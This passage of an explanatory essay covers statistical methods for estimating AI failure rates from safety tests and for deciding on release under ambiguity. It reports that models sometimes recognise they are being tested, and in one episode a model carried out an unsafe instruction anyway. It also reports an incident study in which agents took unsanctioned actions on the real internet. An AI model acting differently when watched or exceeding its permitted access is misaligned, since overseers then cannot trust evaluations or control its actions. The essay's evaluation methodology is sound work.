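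If the suspicion caused that whole difference and occurred in 19% of episodes, the measured rate would be about 36%, compared with 39% without any suspicion. That bias would be small, though it would be larger if the model also had suspicions it didn't state. But the suspicion may not have caused the difference at all, because a more obviously dangerous task could prompt both suspicion and caution. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test where refusing might be correct, but still carried out the unsafe instruction.

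Experiments that directly change a model's beliefs are better evidence of cause, but their results conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that one study found that inserting or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, while another found at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. Studies that altered models' internal activity found effects whose size and direction varied by model. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims should specify which kind of awareness was measured.

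An evaluator can't use a standard factor to correct a failure rate for the model recognizing that it is being tested, since even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The model may behave better because it is being watched, or worse because it believes that nothing it does is real. Making tests harder to distinguish from real use is more practical.

### Tests built from real conversations

Williams and colleagues make their forecasts by having a new model reply to conversation turns sampled at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, so the process that selects prompts from real use is random and known. On all three of their measures of test recognition, the rate for the new replies was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real traffic.

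The sample was still selective in less visible ways. The study used about 1.3 million conversations, all from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and left out temporary chats, business accounts, the API, the coding product and anything with an attached file. For the remaining traffic, the simulation's forecasts were informative but not clearly better than a much simpler method. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as with the previous model did about as well overall. The simulation came closer in 11 of 20 categories. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it came closer in 8. The simulation is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a safety forecast matters most.

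Tools make realistic simulation harder, because a model that edits files or sends network requests changes the environment it then responds to. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses, using its employees' coding sessions. A GPT-5.4-based checker then tried to pick the real session from pairs containing one real and one simulated session. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time at first. Once the imitating model had access to the original session, the code and records of past tool calls, the checker chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

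Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can use public ones. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations per model from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In about 64% of comparisons, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often. For its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute used logs of its own staff's coding sessions as examples of real use.

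Borrowed conversations also pose a problem because they contain replies from whichever model took part in them. Li and colleagues found that all the models they tested judged conversations with Claude models more likely to be real than conversations with GPT or Gemini models. Regenerating up to nine of the last messages with a different model didn't remove the difference. They recommend using conversations with models from the same family as the model under test. OpenAI's study does this, but an evaluator who tests Claude on WildChat's old ChatGPT conversations does not.

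### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in which seven models worked on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs (8.2%), an agent took unsanctioned action on the real internet. This figure is not a failure rate for everyday use. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task by permitted means.

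The binomial interval for 10 out of 122 is about 4% to 15%, but its assumptions don't hold. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and used material that earlier agents had left online. Nor did they share a failure rate:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

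Mythos 5 took such action in 21% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, and the others in none. Weighting the seven models equally would give an overall rate of 3.4%, so the 8.2% partly reflects how many runs AISI gave each model. AISI also ended all the runs within an hour of its security alert. That decision depended on recorded behaviour, so a Bayesian could ignore it as a stopping rule, but a run that AISI cut short might have gone further.

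The ten runs show that these agents can act this way under these conditions. For an organisation that plans to run the same models with open internet access and no classifiers, they are a serious warning even without a precise rate. They can't be used to estimate the rate for the public versions, which have the classifiers on and mostly receive other tasks. A weight limit doesn't solve this, because it adjusts how much each tested case counts and AISI tested no runs with the classifiers on. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts. Finding out would require running the agents with their normal safeguards on a sample of the tasks people give them.

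## How should a decision be made when the evidence gives only a range?

A developer who knows only that the failure rate lies in some range still has to release the system or withhold it. The choice is easy if the whole range lies on one side of the threshold. If the range includes the threshold, the choice depends on a decision rule, and the leading rules can lead to different choices for the same range.

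To compare the rules, suppose that withholding the system is worth 0 and that releasing it with a failure rate of $r$ is worth

$$V(r) = 1 - \frac{r}{1\%}.$$

Releasing a system is worth 1 if it never fails, 0 if it fails 1% of the time, and −2 if it fails 3% of the time. This scale assumes that harm grows in proportion to the failure rate and that benefits and harms balance at 1%, which are judgements that no decision rule can supply.

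The comparison uses three ranges from the invented data set and ignores sampling error. If at least 90% of requests are like batch A and none are uncovered, the failure rate is 0.40–0.96%. If 0.4% of requests are uncovered and at least 90% of the rest are like batch A, the range is 0.40–1.36%. If 5% are uncovered instead, it is 0.38–5.9%.

### Five rules

**Expected utility** is the standard Bayesian rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage derived in 1954 from assumptions about consistent preferences. The evaluator supplies one probability distribution $p$ and picks the option $a$ with the highest average worth $u$:

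$$\max_a \; E_p[u(a)].$$

On the scale above, only the mean failure rate matters. Someone who considers every rate between 0.40% and 1.36% equally likely expects 0.88% and releases. Someone who assigns a 75% probability to 1.36% and 25% to 0.40% expects 1.12% and withholds. The *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019) reports the complaint that this rule ignores the weight of evidence, meaning how much information supports a probability.

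**Maxmin expected utility**, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler put on a formal footing in 1989, requires a set of distributions $\mathcal{P}$ instead of one. The evaluator finds each option's lowest expected worth over the set and picks the option for which it is highest:

$$\max_a \; \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}} E_p[u(a)].$$

With a range of 0.40–0.96%, release is worth at least 0.04, so the evaluator releases. With a range of 0.40–1.36%, its worth could be as low as −0.36, and with 0.38–5.9%, as low as −4.9, so the evaluator withholds in both cases.

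Maxmin is more cautious when the set of distributions is wider. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, control the width with a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. They keep every distribution that makes the data at least $\alpha$ times as likely as the best-fitting distribution does. With $\alpha = 1$, only the best-fitting distributions remain, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0, maxmin guards against every conceivable outcome. This method can't narrow the ranges above, because every set of batch weights fits the data equally well and would remain even with $\alpha = 1$.

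**Minimax regret** also goes back to Savage, in 1951. The regret of an option is the difference between its worth and that of the best option available, and the evaluator makes the largest possible regret as small as possible:

$$\min_a \; \max_{p\in\mathcal{P}} \Big( \max_b E_p[u(b)] - E_p[u(a)] \Big).$$

For the range 0.40–1.36%, releasing has a maximum regret of 0.36, which occurs if the rate is 1.36%. Withholding has a maximum regret of 0.60, which occurs if the rate is 0.40% and the developer gives up a useful product. An evaluator who minimizes maximum regret therefore releases, although maxmin recommends withholding. For the range 0.38–5.9%, the maximum regret is 4.9 for releasing and 0.62 for withholding, so the evaluator withholds.

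With only these two options, minimax regret recommends release exactly when the midpoint of the range is below 1%. An expected-utility maximizer who considered every rate in the range equally likely would do the same, so minimax regret adds no extra caution for ambiguity here. The rule also requires a complete list of options. Regret is measured against the best available option, so adding one that nobody would choose can change which of the others the rule recommends.

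Allowing a partial release also changes the decision. The economist Charles Manski has used minimax regret to argue for splitting patients between two treatments when nobody knows which is better. If the developer can release to a share $\delta$ of users, the regret is $0.36\,\delta$ at the top of the range 0.40–1.36% and $0.60\,(1-\delta)$ at the bottom. These are equal at $\delta = 62.5\%$, which reduces the maximum regret to about 0.23. Even for the range 0.38–5.9%, a developer using minimax regret would release to 11% of users, whereas one using maxmin would still release to none. This calculation assumes that the first users send the same mix of requests as everyone else, and it leaves out what the developer would learn from them.

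**The smooth ambiguity model**, published by Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji in 2005, lets the evaluator choose a degree of caution. Besides the set, the evaluator supplies a weight $\mu$ for each distribution in it and a curve $\varphi$ that penalises low expected worth more than it rewards high expected worth:

$$\max_a \; \sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}} \mu(p)\,\varphi\big(E_p[u(a)]\big).$$

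Suppose the evaluator gives half the weight to 0.40% and half to 1.36%, and uses $\varphi(x) = -e^{-cx}$, where a larger $c$ means more caution. Withholding scores −1 for any $c$. Releasing scores −0.99 if $c = 1$ and −1.18 if $c = 2$, so the evaluator releases in the first case and withholds in the second. The decision is the same as under expected utility when $c$ is close to zero, and the same as under maxmin when $c$ is very large. The evaluator has to justify both $c$ and the weights $\mu$, and can't learn the right $c$ from more test results.

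**E-admissibility**, which the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed in 1974, rules options out without always picking one. An option $a$ is admissible if it is best under at least one distribution in the set:

$$\text{for some } p \in \mathcal{P}: \quad E_p[u(a)] \ge E_p[u(b)] \;\text{ for every option } b.$$

For the range 0.40–0.96%, only release is admissible. For the other two ranges, both release and withholding are admissible, so the evaluator needs a second rule to choose between them. Both would stay admissible if the developer made release worth 0.01 more, whereas any such improvement would break a tie. Levi's rule also excludes a partial release that costs anything to run, because full release is better if $V$ is positive and withholding is better if it is negative. An evaluator who follows minimax regret may still choose the partial release as a hedge.

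| Rule | Evaluator supplies | 0.40–0.96% | 0.40–1.36% | 0.38–5.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, all rates equally likely | one distribution | release | release | withhold |
| Maxmin | a set | release | withhold | withhold |
| Minimax regret, all or nothing | a set and a full list of options | release | release | withhold |
| Smooth ambiguity, half the weight on each end, $c=2$ | a set, weights and a curve | release | withhold | withhold |
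| E-admissibility | a set and a second rule | release | either | either |

Maxmin and minimax regret both recommend release when the range is 0.40–0.96%, but this agreement depends on treating the observed rates as exact. Allowing for sampling error widens the range to between zero and about 1.8%. With this wider range, maxmin recommends withholding, while minimax regret still recommends release because the maximum regret is 0.8 for releasing and 1.0 for withholding.

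Using simulations to choose the best decision rule requires a standard for judging the rules. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) compares decisions based on treating an estimated distribution as true with "robust" decisions, which are chosen to guard against a set of distributions around the estimate. Neither kind did better under every possible true distribution. Treating the estimate as true gave the best average result when all possible true distributions were weighted equally. Robust decisions using a medium-sized set (0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1) gave the best worst-case result.

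A commenter in the forum thread *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities* objects that maxmin makes every action look catastrophic once the set of probabilities is wide enough to be useful. The release example avoids this problem only because withholding is worth exactly 0. If withholding also had uncertain consequences, such as users turning to a more dangerous product, the evaluator would be comparing two worst cases, each of which might depend on a far-fetched assumption.

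### Comparing two systems under the same weights

Some choices don't require any of these rules. Suppose a developer tests two systems on the same prompts. The first fails 0.4%, 5.5% and 6.0% of the time in batches A, B and C, and the second fails 0.8%, 6.5% and 7.0% of the time. If the batch weights are unknown, the failure rate in use could be anywhere from 0.4% to 6.0% for the first system and from 0.8% to 7.0% for the second. Although these ranges overlap almost completely, the first system has the lower failure rate under any weights that apply to both, because it fails less often in every batch.

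But the overlap compares the first system under one mix of requests with the second under another. If the same users would send the same requests to whichever system the developer releases, the same weights apply to both. The second system's failure rate then exceeds the first's by

$$0.4\,w_A + 1.0\,w_B + 1.0\,w_C$$

percentage points. Since the weights add up to one, the gap is between 0.4 and 1.0 points, and the first system is safer under every weighting. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) states the general principle, following the philosopher James Joyce: a rational person must prefer one action to another if its expected utility is higher under every distribution in the set.

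The principle doesn't settle every comparison. The system in the earlier example that fails 1%, 4% and 4% of the time is safer than the first system if less than about 71% of requests resemble batch A, and less safe if more than about 77% do. Between those figures, which system is safer depends on how the other requests divide between B and C.

Uncovered requests can also reverse a comparison. If they make up 5% of use, the first system's advantage of at least 0.4 points on the other 95% contributes at least 0.95 × 0.4, or 0.38 points, overall. To cancel that, its failure rate on uncovered requests would have to be at least 7.6 points higher than the second system's. The evaluator only needs to judge whether a gap that large is plausible, which doesn't require knowing either rate.

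Testing both systems on the same prompts is not enough if someone selected the prompts by attacking one of them, because that system will look worse than it is. The difference could also easily be due to chance. In batch A, failure rates of 0.4% and 0.8% would be only 4 and 8 failures in 1,000 runs. Even a reliable comparison shows only which system is safer, not whether either is safe enough to release.

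### Bayesian objections to sets of distributions

Many Bayesians doubt that caution requires a set of distributions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that people avoid Ellsberg's ambiguous bets because they suspect that whoever offers a bet has some advantage. A single prior can express that suspicion. An evaluator who thinks a developer may have chosen flattering prompts can put more probability on the upper end of the range. If the only possible rates are 0.40% and 1.36%, the evaluator should withhold when the higher rate has a probability above 62.5%. Nehring defends Ellsberg's choices as rational responses to ambiguity in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, and argues that coping with ambiguity means giving up some deeply held views about rational decisions.

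A more technical objection concerns *dilation*, in which learning something makes a range wider. Suppose 3% of a system's outputs are harmful, and a company shows an output to a customer only if the chance of harm is below 5%. It can first consult an untested judge. All it knows is that the judge flags between 20% and 80% of harmful outputs and between 20% and 80% of harmless ones. If these shares are $a$ and $b$, the chance that a flagged output is harmful is

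$$\frac{0.03\,a}{0.03\,a + 0.97\,b},$$

which can be anything from 0.8% to 11%. The range for an output that the judge doesn't flag is exactly the same. The chance of harm was 3% before the verdict and is 0.8–11% after it, whatever the verdict is.

Under maxmin, the company would show the output without consulting the judge but would withhold it after either verdict. It would therefore prefer not to hear the verdict, even for free. A Bayesian with a single prior never has a reason to avoid free information when deciding alone.

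Defenders of sets can reply that the range widens because the verdict might mean almost anything. The endpoints also don't show that, under every distribution in the set, the chances after the two verdicts still average 3%. If the company makes its plan before hearing the verdict, the best plan under maxmin is to show the output either way. But the company must then follow that plan even when applying maxmin again after the verdict favors the opposite. Economists call this conflict dynamic inconsistency. Galeazzi and Rich (2025), in *The evolution of ambiguous beliefs*, note that later research has identified conditions under which it can't arise.

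The opposite problem is that new evidence may not narrow a range at all. *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) describes someone who knows nothing about a coin and keeps every possible prior, including those that give heads a probability of 0% or 100%. After 100 tosses that all land heads, this person's range for the probability of heads on the next toss is still 0–100%.

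Peden and colleagues examined a proposed remedy called Alpha Cut, which discards distributions that gave the observed results too low a probability compared with the best distribution in the set. Alpha Cut can start learning from total ignorance but can then stop. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the range for the chance of another head is 75–100% after a single head and is still 75–100% after 200 heads in a row. A Bayesian with a flat prior would by then put that chance at 99.5%.

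### Betting on an unknown coin

Slow learning would matter less if it didn't lead to worse decisions. *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians* (Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, 2024) tests whether it does, using programs that bet on simulated coin tosses. The programs don't know the coin's chance of heads, which is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, but they do know that it never changes and that the tosses are independent.

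In each game, a program watches four tosses and may then bet on a fifth. A randomly drawn price $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the stakes. A bet on heads wins $1-\delta$ or loses $\delta$, a bet on tails wins $\delta$ or loses $1-\delta$, and abstaining pays nothing. Betting on heads is therefore worthwhile when the chance of heads is above $\delta$, and betting on tails when it is below. Each series has 1,000 games, and the programs remember all earlier tosses in the series. The researchers ran 1,000 series for each coin.

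One program is a standard Bayesian with a flat prior. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, it puts the chance of heads at $(k+1)/(n+2)$. The other programs use a set of priors running from Beta(1, 99), which strongly expects tails, to Beta(99, 1), which strongly expects heads. Their range for the chance of heads is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+100} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{k+99}{n+100}.$$

*Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, a summary essay by Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, reports a test of nine decision rules with this set. The flat-prior Bayesian earned the highest average profit over all the coins. Some of the other programs matched it on the less biased coins, but none ever beat it. It also made an overall loss less often than any of them, although supporters of using sets of probabilities often defend their rules as cautious.

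The follow-up study *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions* (Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues, 2024) reports how often, on average, players made each decision per 1,000 games. For the coin that lands heads 90% of the time, a player who knew the true chance would bet on heads about 900 times.

| Program | Bets on heads | Bets on tails | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
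| Flat-prior Bayesian | 899 | 101 | 0 |
| Set of priors, optimistic rule | 869 | 131 | 0 |
| Set of priors, minimax regret | 856 | 119 | 25 |
| Set of priors, maxmin | 830 | 93 | 77 |

The optimistic rule gives an option's best expected payoff three times the weight of its worst. For programs with a set, it was the most profitable rule and maxmin was the least.

In an early game, after 24 heads in 25 tosses, programs with the set have the same range for heads, 20–98%, but act on it differently. If $\delta$ is 0.55, the optimistic program bets on heads, while the maxmin and minimax regret programs abstain. Another program, which acts on the probability in its range closest to one half, bets on tails. The flat-prior Bayesian puts the chance of heads at 93% and bets on heads.

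The follow-up study also tested a method of updating the set from Dempster–Shafer theory, another framework for ambiguous evidence, in place of the usual one. The ranges narrowed slightly faster, but the profits were practically the same. Peden and colleagues found no improvement from Alpha Cut either.

### Do coin tosses resemble an unknown selection?

These results are partly due to a set of priors whose range narrows unusually slowly as data accumulate. The maxmin program abstains whenever $\delta$ falls within its range, which has width $98/(n+100)$. Averaging this over 1,000 games gives the 77 abstentions in the table. Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, with its usual two imaginary trials, has width $2/(n+2)$, so a maxmin program that used it would abstain only about 3 times. In the game with 24 heads in 25 tosses, that program's range would be 89–96%, and it would bet on heads, as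 the flat-prior Bayesian does.

Peden and colleagues accept that less divergent sets perform better, but argue that these sets represent ignorance less well. Walley's set is a partial counterexample, because its range before any tosses is 0–100%, wider than the slower set's 1–99%. But it builds in other beliefs, such as certainty that an endless series of tosses will include both heads and tails.

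The game also suits a flat prior because its five coins are spread evenly between 10% and 90%, whereas an AI system's failure rate is often far below 10%. A program in the game also makes 1,000 small bets, while a developer makes few release decisions, some of which may be hard to reverse. The difference in number matters less than it seems, since the flat-prior Bayesian was already ahead after five games.

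The most important difference for safety testing is that every program in the study bets on the coin it has been watching, and knows this. Suppose instead that the players watch a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and then bet on a second coin, without knowing how the two are related. A player who treats the second coin as if it were the first will eventually bet on heads whenever $\delta$ is below 0.9. If the second coin's chance of heads is $\theta$, this player's average profit per game is

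$$0.8\,\theta - 0.31.$$

The player's expected payoff is 0.41 if the coins are alike, 0.09 if the second coin is fair, and −0.23 if the second coin lands heads 10% of the time. Watching the first coin for longer would only make the player more confident. A maxmin player who treats every probability of heads as possible for the second coin always abstains and earns nothing. Abstaining is better if the second coin's probability of heads, $\theta$, is below about 39%, and worse if it is above.

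A careful Bayesian would put a prior on how the second coin relates to the first instead of making either choice, but an evaluator who doesn't know how the prompts were selected has little evidence about that relationship. Treating the test as a sample of use can also err towards caution. A flat-prior Bayesian who treated all 2,000 runs in the invented data as draws from use would estimate a failure rate of 3.0% and withhold the system. With the 90%, 8% and 2% mix assumed earlier, the rate is about 0.9% and the system is worth releasing.

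Radzvilas and colleagues don't claim that their results justify abandoning sets of priors, and Peden and colleagues say that the coin game doesn't represent all decision problems. Results differ in other settings. Galeazzi and Rich simulated populations of agents that compete and reproduce according to their payoffs. Agents with sets of distributions did far better than expected-utility maximizers when the agents had to coordinate, and less well when each faced its decisions alone. A developer's release decision looks more like the second case, and attackers aren't trying to coordinate with the developer.

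*Decision-making with possibilistic inferential models* (2021) argues that, even when the model of the data is sound, a Bayesian will consider some decisions profitable that in fact tend to lose, though it does not prove a general theorem.

The coin study is good evidence about the parts of a safety test that resemble its game. When an evaluator repeats one prompt under fixed conditions, or draws requests at random from a stable log of use, each result comes from the source being measured. A set of priors that is very wide and slow to change then wastes information, and a flat prior or Walley's model will usually lead to better decisions. The study gives no evidence on how to handle the batch weights or the uncovered share. An evaluator can therefore model the failure rate of each prompt or batch in the ordinary way and keep a range only for how often users send such requests.

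## Carrying out the analysis step by step

An evaluator can put this combined approach into practice in eight steps:

1. State the decision and the target population.
2. Record how each prompt and condition entered the test, the rule for stopping, and every exclusion.
3. Keep the result of every run.
4. Report a failure rate for each batch before any pooled rate.
5. Give standard errors that treat each prompt's runs as a cluster.
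6. Set an uncovered share and a limit on the weights, and say what evidence supports them.
7. Find the *tipping point*, the smallest value of an assumed quantity that reverses the decision.
8. Choose what to test next.

### Recording the test

For the invented data, the first step could read: "Release the system if it will fail on fewer than 1% of the requests that customers send in the next six months, with the usual safeguards on." This is precise enough to tell whether a given request belongs to the target population. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes a trial that applied NIST's draft guidance to language models that recommend houses to buyers. The alliance found that the highest-stakes decisions were what to measure and why.

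In the second step, the evaluator would record how many prompts the earlier model passed before someone put together batch B, and how many prompts the search tried before it found the five in batch C. The evaluator would also record the test conditions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that one model scored between 74% and 80% on the same 198 questions under different prompt formats and temperatures. Those differences could be due to chance, but Epoch found that the scaffold, the software that operates an agent, has an outsized effect. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends documenting any changes to the set-up along the way, the reasons for them, and their effect on the results.

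The third step needs a file with one row per run, giving the prompt, batch, condition, judge, verdict and full output. Totals alone are not enough to calculate clustered standard errors. Saved outputs also help evaluators find mistakes. In the housing trial, people who checked the raw data found hallucinations and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. The alliance also warns that a vendor may withdraw the judge model, which would break the evaluation. With saved outputs, the evaluator can score the same runs with another judge.

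### Batch rates and their errors

The fourth and fifth steps give this table for the invented data:

| Batch | Prompts | Failure rate | Clustered standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.4% | 0.4 |
| B | 15 | 5.5% | 2.1 |
| C | 5 | 6.0% | 3.7 |
| All | 40 | 3.0% | 0.98 |

Batch C's figure is especially rough. Five prompts are too few for the usual formula, and an interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side would start below zero. Most published benchmark papers omit even a rough error; according to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), only 16% of more than 400 such papers report any statistics.

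### Where the limits could come from

Usage logs are the best source for the uncovered share and the batch weights. An analyst draws a random sample of requests and records whether each one resembles batch A, B, C or none of them. If all of 1,000 requests fit a batch, the zero-failure rule gives an upper limit of about 0.3% for the uncovered share. The sorting requires judgement, because a request can share a topic with a tested prompt and still be much more dangerous. Two people could sort the same requests separately to show how much the result depends on who sorts them.

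Software testers have a similar tool, the *operational profile*, which describes how often users are expected to supply each kind of input. Testers who draw their cases from the profile can directly estimate the failure rate in use. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025) tried this with DistilBERT, a small language model that classified texts as positive or negative. They treated three public collections of labelled texts as records of use and, with a framework called DeepSample, compared seven ways of choosing which texts to test.

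With 200 tests, simple random sampling found between 16 and 23 errors on average. A method that favoured texts on which the model was less confident found between 75 and 85. The method corrects for the unequal selection with weights, as importance sampling does, so a text that was five times as likely to be chosen counts a fifth as much. Testers can therefore estimate a failure rate from a search for failures, provided they know how likely each input was to be selected. The evaluator in the invented example doesn't know this for batch C.

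Methods that found more errors did not generally estimate accuracy better. Simple random sampling often gave some of the most accurate estimates. A form of stratified sampling, which divides the texts into groups before drawing from them, found at least 70 errors in every collection but often estimated accuracy less well. The variable used to guide sampling also mattered. One method that used the entropy of the model's predictions (a measure of their uncertainty) found only 3.5 errors on average in one collection, while random sampling found about 16.

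DistilBERT chose between two labels and was wrong on roughly 8% to 11% of the texts. A chatbot's harmful answers may be much rarer, and its confidence may not predict them. The study also assumed that the text collections represented real use, which an evaluator without usage logs can't check.

If no logs exist, the evaluator can ask people who know the product and its customers. *Embracing Ambiguity* (Long, 2025) proposes describing each stakeholder, such as a content moderator or a product manager, by a distribution of prompts, a distribution of settings such as temperature, and a risk threshold. On the invented data, an office customer whose requests are 98% like batch A and 1% like each of the others would see a failure rate of about 0.5%. A moderation team whose requests are 40% like A, 40% like B and 20% like C would see about 3.5%. The developer might reasonably release the system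 to the office customer but not to the moderation team.

Long also turns stakeholders' beliefs about failure rates into priors. A stakeholder states an average rate and an interval, and the evaluator looks for a Beta distribution that matches them. The match will usually be approximate, because a Beta distribution has only two parameters, while the average and the two ends of the interval impose three constraints. If a stakeholder gives only an average and a rough width, Long suggests a prior with the weight of two or five imaginary runs, which real results would soon outweigh.

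Long uses "ambiguity" more broadly than decision theorists do. In Long's sense, many settings have nearly the same average risk but different worst outcomes, and stakeholders disagree about what is acceptable. The framework still helps when the weights are unknown, because the lowest and highest rates across stakeholders form a range, but that range is only as good as the stakeholders' distributions. When real people aren't available, Long simulates them from public datasets and presents this as a sensitivity analysis, not a replacement for human judgement. Simulated stakeholders provide no evidence about what a product's customers will send.

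Earlier releases can provide evidence about the weight limit. If the weight limit is $\Gamma$ and nothing else differs, the failure rate in use must be within a factor of $\Gamma$ of the tested rate. A developer whose last system failed ten times less often in use than in testing can rule out any limit below 10 for a test built in the same way. A ratio near 1 doesn't confirm a small limit, since large differences in frequency may have cancelled out. For GPT-5.5's harassment test, the rates differed by a factor of about 300, so the weight limit would have to be at least that large, which would make it almost useless.

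Comparing tests with incident reports is harder, because people don't notice or report every failure. In a report on monitoring AI systems after deployment, NIST (2026) found repeated calls for more guidance on field studies and incident monitoring.

### Finding the tipping point

Suppose the developer will withhold the system unless the upper rate is below 1%. If $U$ is the upper rate on covered requests and every uncovered request might fail, the upper rate reaches 1% when the uncovered share is

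$$u^* = \frac{1\% - U}{100\% - U}.$$

Better evidence about the batch mix would raise the tipping point above the 0.04% calculated earlier, but not by much:

| Minimum share of covered requests like batch A | Upper rate on covered requests | Tipping point for the uncovered share |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.96% | 0.04% |
| 95% | 0.68% | 0.32% |
| 99% | 0.46% | 0.55% |
| 100% | 0.40% | 0.60% |

If the evaluator thinks that several percent of requests are uncovered, no amount of work on the batch mix will lead to release. The useful question is then how often the uncovered requests fail. With at least 90% of the rest like batch A, the upper rate reaches 1% when the failure rate on uncovered requests is

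$$f^* = 0.96\% + \frac{0.04\%}{u}.$$

That failure rate is about 5% if 1% of requests are uncovered, 1.8% if 5% are, and 1.4% if 10% are. Judging whether such a rate is plausible is easier than showing that almost no requests are uncovered.

No value of the weight limit $\Gamma$ changes the developer's decision under this rule. The upper rate is 3% when $\Gamma$ is 1 and rises with $\Gamma$, so the developer always withholds the system. A regulator trying to show that the system is too dangerous would instead use the lower rate, $3\%/\Gamma$, which stays above 1% as long as $\Gamma$ is below 3, or below about 1.4 after allowing for sampling error. The regulator's case would be weak, because two of the three batches came from looking for failures and a difference of more than a factor of 3 would not be surprising.

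All the tipping points for release are calculated as if the observed rates were exact. With sampling error included, the one-sided 95% upper limit on batch A's failure rate is about 1.06%. So even if every request resembled batch A, the existing runs would not quite show that the failure rate is below 1%. The evaluator needs more data before any assumption about use can justify release.

### Choosing what to test next

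With the mix of 90%, 8% and 2% assumed earlier, batch A contributes about 80% of the variance in the estimated rate because of its large weight. Running its 20 prompts an unlimited number of times would reduce its standard error only from 0.40 to 0.35 points. Spreading 1,000 runs over 200 new prompts of the same kind would reduce it to about 0.22 points.

Prompts drawn at random from real use are better still, because the evaluator doesn't need to know the batch weights or the uncovered share. Suppose the evaluator draws 1,000 requests and runs each once. If four fail, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate in use is about 0.91%, and the developer can release the system. If five fail, the limit is about 1.05%. This assumes that future requests will resemble the sampled ones.

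The chance of success depends heavily on the true failure rate. If the rate is 0.4%, the evaluator has about a 63% chance of seeing four or fewer failures. If it is 0.9%, that chance is about 5%, and the evaluator would need around 27,000 requests to have a 50% chance of showing that the rate is below 1%. A developer who expects a rate that close to the threshold might do better to make the system safer than to measure the rate more precisely.

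Some evaluators can read real requests but can test only a few. Setting aside sampling error in the batches, they could try to show that the uncovered share is below 0.04%, which would require sorting about 7,400 requests and finding none uncovered. Alternatively, if 5% of requests are uncovered, they could test 169 of those. If none failed, the upper limit on the failure rate among uncovered requests would be just under the tipping point of 1.8%. Collecting the 169 would require sorting about 3,400 requests, less than half as many as the first approach.

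To choose which settings to test next, Long divides the uncertainty about a failure rate by its distance from the threshold, which favors settings where the rate is uncertain or close to the threshold. A simplified version works for the three batches. Dividing each standard error by the distance from 1% gives 0.67 for A, 0.46 for B and 0.74 for C. The next tests would go to batch C, even if only 2% of requests resemble it. Averaging the score over prompts drawn from a stakeholder's distribution, as Long does, would avoid this problem, but that distribution is unknown in the invented example, so the evaluator should start by sampling real requests.

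### What to disclose

NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and intended for voluntary adoption. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes or summarizes several of them. The draft suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for each test item as well as totals, and it lists publishing transcripts as an emerging practice. The draft also covers the number of trials per item and two sources of variation, the randomness of outputs and the "hypothetical sampling of test items". It warns that the analysis may leave out the effects of prompt format and test environment.

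Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, adds that evaluators should report confidence intervals or standard errors, state whether a benchmark measures the quantity of interest directly or serves as a proxy for it, and avoid claims beyond the benchmark's scope.

These recommendations fit the first five steps well. Neither Princeton nor Smith mentions a range over unknown prompt frequencies or a tipping point. The draft also focuses on measuring capabilities, and the guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes red-teaming, tests of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results.

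*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) recommends stating the intended claim, the data, the scoring, the sample, the unit of aggregation and the conditions under which the result applies. A short report on the invented data could combine these with the last three steps:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release the system if it will fail on fewer than 1% of customers' requests in the next six months. We will withhold it unless the upper rate is below 1%. |
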